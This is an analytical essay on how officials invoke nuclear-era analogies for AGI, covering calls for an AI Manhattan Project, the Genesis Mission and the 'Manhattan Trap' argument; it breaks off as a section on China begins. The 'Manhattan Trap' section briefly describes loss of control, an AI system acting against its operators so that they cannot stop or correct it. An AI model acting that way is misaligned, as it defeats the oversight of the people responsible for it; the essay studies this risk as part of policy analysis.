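# Nuclear-era analogies in officials' reasoning about AGI

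## The atomic precedents and how officials reason from them

Nuclear-era analogies compare artificial intelligence (AI) to the atomic weapons, programmes and treaties of the twentieth century. Government officials use them to explain what very capable AI could mean for national power and public safety, and to argue for policies such as a state crash programme or an international inspectorate. Analysts have also likened AI to electricity and the Industrial Revolution, among many other things, but Gibbons (2026) judges in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison has prevailed and is now ubiquitous in government rhetoric.

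The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in its 2024 annual report that the country race to acquire advanced AI through "a Manhattan Project-like program". Gibbons also cites the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, in connection with a visit to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which grew out of the original project. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites, as Klyman and Piliero recount in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). In September 2026 a candidate to succeed him called for AI regulation akin to that for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The nuclear comparison can thus support both racing to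 build AI and regulating it, since Wright and the commission were thinking of how fast the United States built the bomb, while Guterres and the candidate were thinking of the controls that came after it.

Company executives also compare AI to nuclear technology. Elon Musk has called AI a significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, has suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants. Officials often hear from executives. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed a Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and worked to create narratives about AI's past, present and future. Some of what legislators now say about AI and its precedents may therefore have begun as industry testimony.

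### AI terms and nuclear terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as capable people. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* sets a higher bar, reserving "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses humans in every cognitive field. There is no agreed test for either, so two officials can look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI.

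American usage became harder to follow in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in public statements, on websites and in reports. *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Justice Department passed the instruction to its staff a week later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularised the word for an intellect that greatly surpasses human abilities in almost every area, but in federal documents from late 2026 it may refer to any AI system, including a spam filter.

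A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets the public download the weights. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models.

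Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the scarce ingredients known as fissile material. Making them takes industrial facilities, either centrifuges to enrich uranium or reprocessing plants to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Because nuclear technology is dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, governments and the IAEA apply safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone is diverting material to weapons. Safeguards are one tool of nonproliferation, the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states or groups.

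States that already have nuclear weapons rely on deterrence. A state deters an act by credibly threatening to make it fail or to inflict harm that outweighs the gain. When two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being struck first, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction (MAD).

### The nuclear age in eight dates

- 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin, the first known nuclear fission.
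- 1945: The United States tests an atomic bomb in New Mexico in July and destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.
- 1946: Washington presents the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations.
- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- 1953: President Dwight Eisenhower proposes sharing civilian nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech.
- 1957: The IAEA comes into being, with its seat in Vienna.
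- 1968: The Nonproliferation Treaty opens for signature.
- 1972: Washington and Moscow sign their first agreements limiting strategic arms.

Officials who invoke the atomic age may mean any part of this history, and in speeches they seldom name the year. The years up to 1945 offer a model of urgency and secrecy. By 1968 the two superpowers could destroy each other and had come to share an interest in limiting what third countries could do, so a lesson from one period can be wrong for the other.

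### What an analogy does for a decision-maker

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong gave an influential account of such reasoning in *Analogies at War* (1992). He defines a historical analogy as an inference that two events which agree in one respect may also agree in others. An official who accepts the inference uses the earlier event to define the current situation, estimate the stakes and identify a possible course of action. The official can also use it to rank the options, because the earlier event seems to show which would succeed, which would be morally right and which would be dangerous.

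Khong tested the account on President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 decisions to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South, using declassified papers and interviews with former officials. Johnson liked to cite the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, but Khong found that the Korean War had the most influence in private deliberations. The Korean analogy implied that the fighting was an invasion by a communist northern neighbour rather than a civil war. It also implied that American troops were the remedy and would probably succeed, since South Korea had survived. But China had entered the Korean War in late 1950 as American-led forces neared its border, so Johnson's advisers ruled out invading North Vietnam and kept the bombing gradual.

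A sceptic can argue that leaders choose a policy on other grounds and then look for a precedent to sell it. Khong replied that officials used the same analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade, and that the Korean analogy explains the particular form of the intervention. A general fear of communism would explain why officials sent troops, but it would explain their restraint less well.

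One of Johnson's officials, Under Secretary of State George Ball, did test the Korean precedent. He pointed out that in Korea the United States had fought with a United Nations mandate, alongside a stable government and against an open invasion, and that it had none of these in Vietnam. He thought the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was a better guide. His colleagues listened, gave reasons why the United States was unlike France, and continued to reason from Korea.

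*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) cites a 1973 study by the historian Ernest May, who found that policymakers tend to seize the first comparison that comes to mind without checking whether it fits. May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt later offered a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which grew out of their teaching of officials at Harvard. They advised officials who were considering a precedent to first separate what they knew about the present case from what was unclear and what they merely presumed, then write down how the two cases were alike and how they differed. One of their cautionary cases is the swine flu scare of 1976, when American health officials, with the 1918 pandemic in mind, vaccinated some 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

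### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how scholars compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, using keywords such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace" together with "artificial intelligence", and followed up the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to military uses of AI, which left 43 works.

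The atomic precedents fall into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, where scholars study the years between the discovery of fission and the first attempts at control. They ask, among other things, whether secrecy works. The physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to withhold fission research, with limited success at best, and Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, concludes that a project racing towards powerful AI could not count on a long secret lead for its safety work.

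Work in the second area, international security, draws on the theory of deterrence and arms races. Most writers in this area avoid calling AI competition as a whole an "arms race" because AI is not a weapon system. Several prefer "technology race". In one model of such a race, spending on safety can raise the total risk if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

A third group of works covers international institutions. The IAEA is the most popular model, and verification is the main concern. The last and newest group covers domestic safety regulation. It draws on nuclear power station licensing, accident liability law and near-miss reporting, and Hatz finds it rather optimistic.

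Her main argument is a response to critics who reject the comparison because AI and nuclear technology differ so much. She argues that the two need to be closely alike only for someone who wants to copy a nuclear policy, and the works in her sample use the comparison for other purposes.

Atomic history gives officials a vocabulary for reasoning about AGI. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed condition in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, borrows its logic from mutual assured destruction (MAD), and comparing the two helps to show where the new situation differs. The history also offers warnings. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to lock in American superiority, which suggests that rivals will reject an AI agreement that freezes one country's lead. Officials can also learn from the differences between the two fields, such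 as when a policy that worked for uranium will fail for software. Finally, the history widens the range of options that people will discuss. An international monopoly on advanced chips sounds less eccentric given that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr seriously proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt.

This is a persuasive defence of scholarship, but it applies less well to government. Hatz's selection rules favour authors who had already found a nuclear case worth learning from, and those authors had room to state their reservations. A secretary of energy who says "Manhattan Project 2" states the similarity but not the differences. Widening the options also doesn't favour any particular policy, since the precedents that make it possible to discuss an international monopoly do the same for a secret crash programme.

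### The case that AI is a different kind of technology

The most common objection to the nuclear analogy is that AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads through the whole economy, as electricity did, whereas a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device. Klyman and Piliero make this case in detail with a table of likenesses and differences, much as Neustadt and May recommended. Both technologies involve catastrophic risk, dual use, military applications and great-power rivalry. Unlike nuclear technology, AI is general-purpose, decentralised, often openly available and increasingly cheap, and the private sector leads its development.

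Nuclear technology and AI differ in three ways that affect control. First, a country can run power reactors on supplied fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those activities. AI has no comparable line between civilian and weapons use, because a system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist find a nerve agent. Second, reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed, while users can download openly released model weights and cheaply remove the built-in safeguards. Third, governments do not own the means of producing AI. In 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two.

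Klyman and Piliero therefore want rules on behaviour more than limits on possession. They point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies restrained how their ships manoeuvred near each other without giving any up. They criticise the nuclear analogy but concede that it holds closely in one respect, since training an advanced model requires specialised chips just as a bomb requires fissile material, and few actors have enough of them. They also recommend that Washington and Beijing share safety technology, citing the American locks for nuclear weapons that Moscow learned about during the Cold War.

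The objection is strongest against treating AI in general as a weapon, because most uses of AI resemble accounting software more than warheads. It is weaker against a claim about a few frontier models, or about a superintelligence that might give its owner a decisive advantage. Officials who compare AI with the bomb should therefore at least specify which AI they mean. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) similarly limits the nuclear comparison to AI's worst risks, and compares its effect on work to the Industrial Revolution and its spread to earlier computing. On this view, ordinary audits and liability rules suffice for most applications, and only the extreme ones call for capability thresholds and international coordination.

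There are many analogies besides these three. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law, collected 55 analogies for AI, along with some of the policy implications of each, and reviewed cases in which the choice of analogy materially influenced internet and AI policy. People have compared AI to fire, the human brain and first contact with aliens. Nuclear analogies also compete with each other. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, favors a comparison to nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain breakdown of global systems after a war, over one to the nuclear attack itself. It warns that the image of sudden annihilation encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

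### Does the framing change minds?

Khong's evidence comes from a single war. Experiments could show more directly whether a nuclear comparison changes what people want done about AI, but there is little experimental evidence, and the best of it is about other subjects.

Blair and colleagues ran three preregistered survey experiments on 4,444 American adults in 2023 and 2024. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and a president's response to it, and a randomly chosen group also read a historical analogy that the president used to justify the response. In one scenario, China builds a military base in Panama and the president orders a naval blockade, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Across the three studies, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points and belief that the policy would succeed by 7.8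 points. It had a larger effect on favourable views of the president's own qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history, which rose by 14.2 points.

Analogies to the Vietnam and Philippine-American wars had no significant effect. They warned against regime change in Iran but did not directly support the limited strike that the president chose. Analogies worked better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but the third study detected no difference between an analogy and expert advice. None of the scenarios concerned AI, and the respondents were members of the public. The researchers did not test officials but expect similar results from them, because experimental effects on the public have tended to recur in elite samples.

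*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 study by the AI governance research group GovAI, is the closest experiment on AI. It randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none. One article urged investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that an AI arms race could raise the risk of catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but added an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all. The articles did little to change preferences, except that the Musk version cut agreement with more military investment in AI by 27%. The warning alone cannot explain this result, since the Hawking version also mentioned catastrophic war. Every respondent had first read that an AI arms race was beginning, so the study cannot show how the phrase "arms race" itself affects opinion. It also did not mention nuclear weapons as a precedent.

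Two very small tests used scenarios closer to a Cold War crisis. The forum user mikko asked Americans to imagine being president and deciding whether to strike China after a sudden AI breakthrough there. Neither this scenario nor a separate exercise about whom to trust with superintelligence significantly changed attitudes to cooperation. However, the two samples had only 40 and 39 people, most of whom already favoured cooperation. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a similar test on 42 members of an online group, in which a crisis scenario slightly raised estimates of the chance of US-China cooperation. With samples this small, a test could miss a substantial effect or show one by chance.

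None of these studies presented serving officials with a nuclear analogy for AI. The better evidence about such officials is still the kind of record Khong used, which shows what advisers wrote to one another before a decision. He worked from papers that were more than twenty years old.

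## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

American officials have used the name "Manhattan Project" for two different AI programmes. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a crash effort to build AGI before China does, which would copy the original project's purpose. A year later, President Trump ordered a programme to use AI in the national laboratories so that government scientists make discoveries faster. That programme has inherited some of the original project's institutions.

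### How the original project worked

The US Army took charge of the bomb project in 1942, and Leslie Groves, a general from the Corps of Engineers, commanded it from that September. At its peak it employed some 130,000 people, most of whom built or ran factories. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. Private firms did much of the work. DuPont, for example, built Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plants and was the only customer for what they made.

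The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion in 1940s dollars and produced two types of working weapon in three years. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina attribute that speed to unusual conditions. Physicists had already worked out the principles of fission, so the remaining hard problems were mostly engineering, such as separating uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238. Refugees from Central Europe had joined a young generation of American physicists, and the war allowed the government to set almost all of them to work on one goal. Success was also unmistakable, since the Trinity test in July 1945 showed everyone on the project that the bomb worked.

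Most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, and Congress funded it with few members knowing its purpose. Despite this secrecy, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was a close copy of it.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI reached Washington from Silicon Valley. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in spring 2024. On 4 June 2024 he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay predicting AGI by 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the prediction rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Progress since then has made the date harder to dismiss.

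Aschenbrenner's chapter on a government takeover, *IV. The Project*, begins with Leó Szilárd's experience. Most people at first thought an atomic bomb was a remote possibility, and colleagues mocked Szilárd's appeals for secrecy. Experimental results then convinced the sceptical scientists, and once most of them believed a bomb was near, the government felt it had to act. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same course. As models improve, scientists, executives and officials will gradually agree that superintelligence is close, and the state will step in. He expects the government to absorb the leading laboratories into a national project in 2027 or 2028, and he wants the laboratories protected as closely as the B-21 bomber.

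Aschenbrenner presents his case for a government AI project reluctantly. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach quotes him as saying that he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry", and points out that a few pages later he calls for a nationalisation without precedent in American peacetime.

A forum reply, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, questions the historical pattern. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet the state never ran a secret crash programme to create the electricity industry. It let private firms develop the technology and became one customer among many. The bomb is a fair model for AGI if AGI is a single device whose secret the state can keep. But if AGI is a general supply of intelligence used by thousands of products, the state can keep its own military applications secret without controlling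 the whole industry. Aschenbrenner assumes the first case, as do most people who have since discussed an AI Manhattan Project.

### The commission's recommendation

Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and all twelve commission members voted to approve the report.

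The commission also recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense assign a "DX Rating" to items that AI developers need. That rating is the highest priority under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which requires suppliers to fill certain government-backed orders before all others.

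The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition describes superintelligence, and a system that only equalled people would meet the first condition but not the second. Congress would therefore have had no clear way to tell when the programme had reached its goal.

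The commission offered little evidence of a race. It held six hearings with 59 witnesses and found that the United States led in AI models and total compute, and that the United States and its allies led in advanced chips. It found that China had made rapid progress but with mixed success. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission's full 793-page report mentioned AGI only in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

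Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, gave a different justification in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress might surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they thought. His interview followed a striking release by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which made his warning more plausible. But this reasoning always favors racing, because even a lack of evidence about the rival counts as a reason to hurry.

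Kuiken also said that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme were contracts with industry, and that an AGI project would work the same way. He was right that companies like DuPont did much of the building, but Groves directed the contractors and took delivery of everything they produced, whereas AI companies have their own plans and many other customers. When Axios asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks to confront and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. His answer addresses who should own AGI, but not the danger that neither government could control it.

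### Wright and the Genesis Mission

Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the comparison at cabinet level in February 2025, when he referred to a "Manhattan Project 2." His department descends from the original project, so the phrase also had institutional appeal. He returned to the theme that July and, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, linked it to a revival of nuclear power that would supply the electricity.

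On 24 November 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) named the Apollo programme as the inspiration, and Wright mentioned both. Like the Manhattan Project, Apollo was a government race against a rival, but it was public and did not produce a weapon.

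Trump told the Department of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that joins the laboratories' supercomputers to the government's scientific datasets. Researchers are to use it to train scientific foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks in a field, and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of an experiment. The priority fields include fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) added a target of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. It said about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff were available for the work. The mission's national security work includes keeping the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable.

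The order set these deadlines for the energy secretary:

| Time after the order | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing resources available |
| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for experiments run by robots and AI |
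| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge |
| One year, then yearly | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president on results and needs |

None of these tasks is to build AGI, and the order never mentions it. The Genesis Mission is therefore the laboratory programme, not the AGI programme the commission wanted. The two are easy to confuse because the order opens by declaring that America is in a race for global technology dominance in AI, an opening that would also suit a crash programme. The Manhattan comparison makes what is mostly a research infrastructure project seem as urgent as a weapons race.

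The order also committed no funding, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, and Scientific American noted that it followed massive cuts to research grants. Officials have since found some funding. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) listed nearly 300 winning projects in July 2026. Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that in October the department awarded another $159 million for second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers.

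By then the Department of Energy was following Trump's instruction on vocabulary. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the projects as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". A reader who knows the older meaning of "superintelligence" could easily conclude that the government had started the crash programme after all.

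After a year, the Department of Energy counted 297 projects and claimed "billions in public-private partnerships" in *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, was still short of public money. He had spent months asking Congress for more (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*), and he rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Groves never had to ask for Manhattan Project funding in public, because the War Department hid his budget from most of Congress.

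### The sums compared

In 2019, Martin and Halina converted the Manhattan Project's original $2 billion cost into about $30 billion. Prices have risen by more than a quarter since then, so the figure is now close to $40 billion. But the economy of the 1940s was much smaller, so the share of national output is a better measure of effort. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner put the project's cost at 0.4% of US gross domestic product in its peak year.

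| Programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, whole cost in 1940s dollars | $2 billion |
| Manhattan Project, whole cost in today's dollars | Nearly $40 billion |
| 0.4% of today's US output | About $120 billion a year |
| Genesis Mission, second-phase awards of October 2026 | $159 million |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, 2025 | About $400 billion |

The four companies' spending in 2025 was about ten times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, and roughly 1.3% of US output. Some of it paid for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, so the AI share was lower. Even so, these companies invest as much as the October Genesis awards in less than four hours. The awards don't include the laboratories' existing supercomputers and salaries, or any partnership money, but adding these would not bring Genesis near the wartime scale.

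Martin and Halina doubted that anyone would soon spend that much on AI. They thought the world as a whole might invest such a sum over several decades, but that only a wealthy state, probably at war, could concentrate it on one project. Private investors have since proved them wrong. The New Atlantis put the yearly investment committed to Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank, at roughly $100 billion. This removes the objection that nobody could afford a state project, but raises another, that AI companies do not need government money as Los Alamos did.

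### What a state project could add

The best argument for a state project is security. Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights unless the government helps. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and says that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. If that is right, China may also get the model that wins an American company the race. Intelligence agencies can vet staff and counter foreign spies in ways that a company cannot.

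A national project would also have advantages in speed and scale. A DX rating would give AI developers top priority for scarce equipment, and the government can offer federal land and speed up permits for power stations. Rival companies now divide the country's chips and researchers and repeat much of each other's work. A single project could pool those chips and researchers, which would matter most if the largest training run decided the race.

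The accountability argument for a state project appeals to people who are otherwise wary of a race. Gibbons compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Either executive can release a model that other people might use to harm millions, and neither was elected. Under a state project, elected officials would answer for such decisions and Congress could hold hearings on them.

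Each of these benefits is smaller than it first appears. The Manhattan Project had army guards and censored mail, yet Fuchs still gave its secrets away. *America's Superintelligence Project* concedes that a secure national project would be hard to set up. Gibbons's comparison about accountability also applies to the state. Under the US government's own rules, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. Nationalising AGI could move the decision from a few executives to one politician. Several of the benefits also do not require a takeover, because the government could help companies guard their model weights while leaving them in private hands. Atomic energy law settled the same question of ownership and command for the bomb.

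### Private finance and the missing finish line

The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that AI differs from the Manhattan Project most in its political economy. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. In his *Financial Times* column, Tooze writes that the bomb was a model of state-run industrial policy, while AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms, and Wall Street now finances its expansion. The people who warn about AI's dangers and ask for regulation also have shares to sell, so the public suspects them of trying to protect their market position.

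This objection applies to both meanings of the phrase. The Genesis Mission's officials depend on partners who own much of the computing power and can leave. A crash programme would have to buy out or command companies whose value depends on products they sell to everyone, and any official who wanted to halt it would have to consider pension funds as well as generals. Private interests also played a part in the nuclear age. In the same column, Tooze cites a Brookings Institution study that put American spending on nuclear weapons at $5.5 trillion between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and notes that contractors lobbied to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would continue. Private investors now carry the risk from the start, instead of being paid by the state to take part.

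Gathering talent is as hard as redirecting money. Martin and Halina point out that the wartime government could move physicists to a remote site and forbid them to talk about their work. Today's AI researchers work for competing firms on high pay, and many are foreign citizens who could leave. A project that conscripted researchers or paid them badly might lose the people it needed most, although Aschenbrenner's version would keep them by absorbing the entire companies they work for.

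A deeper problem is that AGI has no agreed test, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos knew what a bomb was supposed to do. Martin and Halina note that biologists have similar trouble deciding which animal behaviour is evidence of general intelligence. Without an equivalent of the Trinity test, a programme can keep spending after it has succeeded, or declare success too early. A supporter could answer that the government doesn't need to settle what intelligence is and could choose a practical milestone, such as an AI system that does all the work of a leading laboratory's research staff. That would help with planning, but rivals might pick different milestones, and each could believe it was ahead or behind.

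Part of their critique has weakened. They thought a crash programme would be a poor investment because nobody understood the principles of intelligence the way physicists understood fission by 1942. Developers have since built very capable systems without such a theory, largely by training bigger models with more data and compute. A government could do the same, but it would still have no theory to predict how the resulting system would behave. That is a bigger problem for controlling the system than for building it quickly.

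### Was there a race?

Fear of Hitler drove the original Manhattan Project. German scientists had discovered fission, and the refugees at Los Alamos had good reason to expect a German bomb. But by mid-1942 the German leadership had decided against a full-scale programme, because a bomb would have come too late for the war and required materials that arms factories needed. Most of the Americans did not know that they were well ahead and that Germany had hardly started.

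In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. By then, fear of a "missile gap" had led the United States to speed up its missile programme. Critics of the commission think its recommendation makes the same kind of mistake. If China's leaders are not sprinting to AGI, an American sprint could persuade them to start.

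American officials have also underestimated a rival. They expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Chinese companies are also much closer competitors in AI than Germany was in nuclear physics, as DeepSeek showed. But the commission did not show that China has a state programme aimed at AGI, which is different from having a strong industry. Establishing how Beijing organises its own mobilisation, and whether AGI is the aim, requires Chinese sources. The German case does show that anyone proposing a race should first find out whether the other side is pursuing the same goal.

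### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a mistake even if its advocates' premises hold. Those premises are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care most about their own survival. For the advantage to be decisive, the technology must arrive suddenly, since rivals would match gradual progress. It must also be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent, or the loser could still threaten retaliation.

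If all that is true, they argue, a racing state has to survive three dangers. The first is war, because China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. Washington could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, could not see how close the project was to completion, or expected to win themselves. In the first case, there would be no race to win. The second is unlikely because the project would be too large to hide. In the third, the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Leaks to foreign spies would also erase the project's lead, but preventing them would make an attack more likely.

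The second danger is loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they point out that a system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers, and that the sudden leap in ability that makes it decisive would also leave little time to develop controls. The third danger is that an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect, because whoever controlled such a system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the public as over foreign armies.

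They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In a trust dilemma, it would rather hold back if its rival does too, and races only for fear that the rival will. They illustrate this with payoffs, which for one state come to:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

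If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine. With these numbers even a suspicious government should hold back, but the result depends heavily on the 2, which is the value of winning alone. If that value were 9, the government would need better than even odds that its rival will hold back. If it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always better. Aschenbrenner and Kuiken would presumably choose a high number, because they expect an American victory to be safe and a Chinese one to be a disaster. The three dangers are in effect reasons to choose a low number.

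Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a race could start despite the risk of losing control. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as loss of control, they will build it. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement that both sides can verify, to reduce the 20% chance that China will build one.

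Later work has taken up the argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

One reply is that the trap applies only to governments that expect AGI to give them a decisive military advantage. A government might want AGI for its economic benefits, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, and a country can gain those by spreading the technology through its industries without inventing it first. Much AI policy, including the Genesis Mission, can be defended this way, but the commission's proposal cannot, because a country that can safely come second does not need a Manhattan Project.

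Private development is a harder objection for them to answer. They expect an agreement to be verifiable partly because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the economy. That would be true of a new Los Alamos, but much less so of companies that train frontier models for paying customers in the same data centres that might one day train a superintelligence. A government that wanted to hold back would first have to restrain its own industry and then convince its rival that it had done so.

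## China's "two bombs, one satellite" and AI self-reliance

"Two bombs, one satellite" (*liang dan yi xing*) is the Chinese name for the programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and its first satellite. The Chinese word *dan* covers both bombs and missiles, so the two "bombs" were originally the nuclear weapon, whether atomic or hydrogen, and the missile that carried it. English accounts often take them to be the atomic and the hydrogen bomb.

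Chinese leaders cite the "two bombs, one satellite" programme as proof that the country can master technologies that foreigners refuse to sell it. In 2023 a prominent computer scientist asked them to treat AGI as the modern equivalent of that programme. Whether they have done so matters to the American argument for a crash programme, because that argument assumes China is already racing to AGI.

### The programme and its legend

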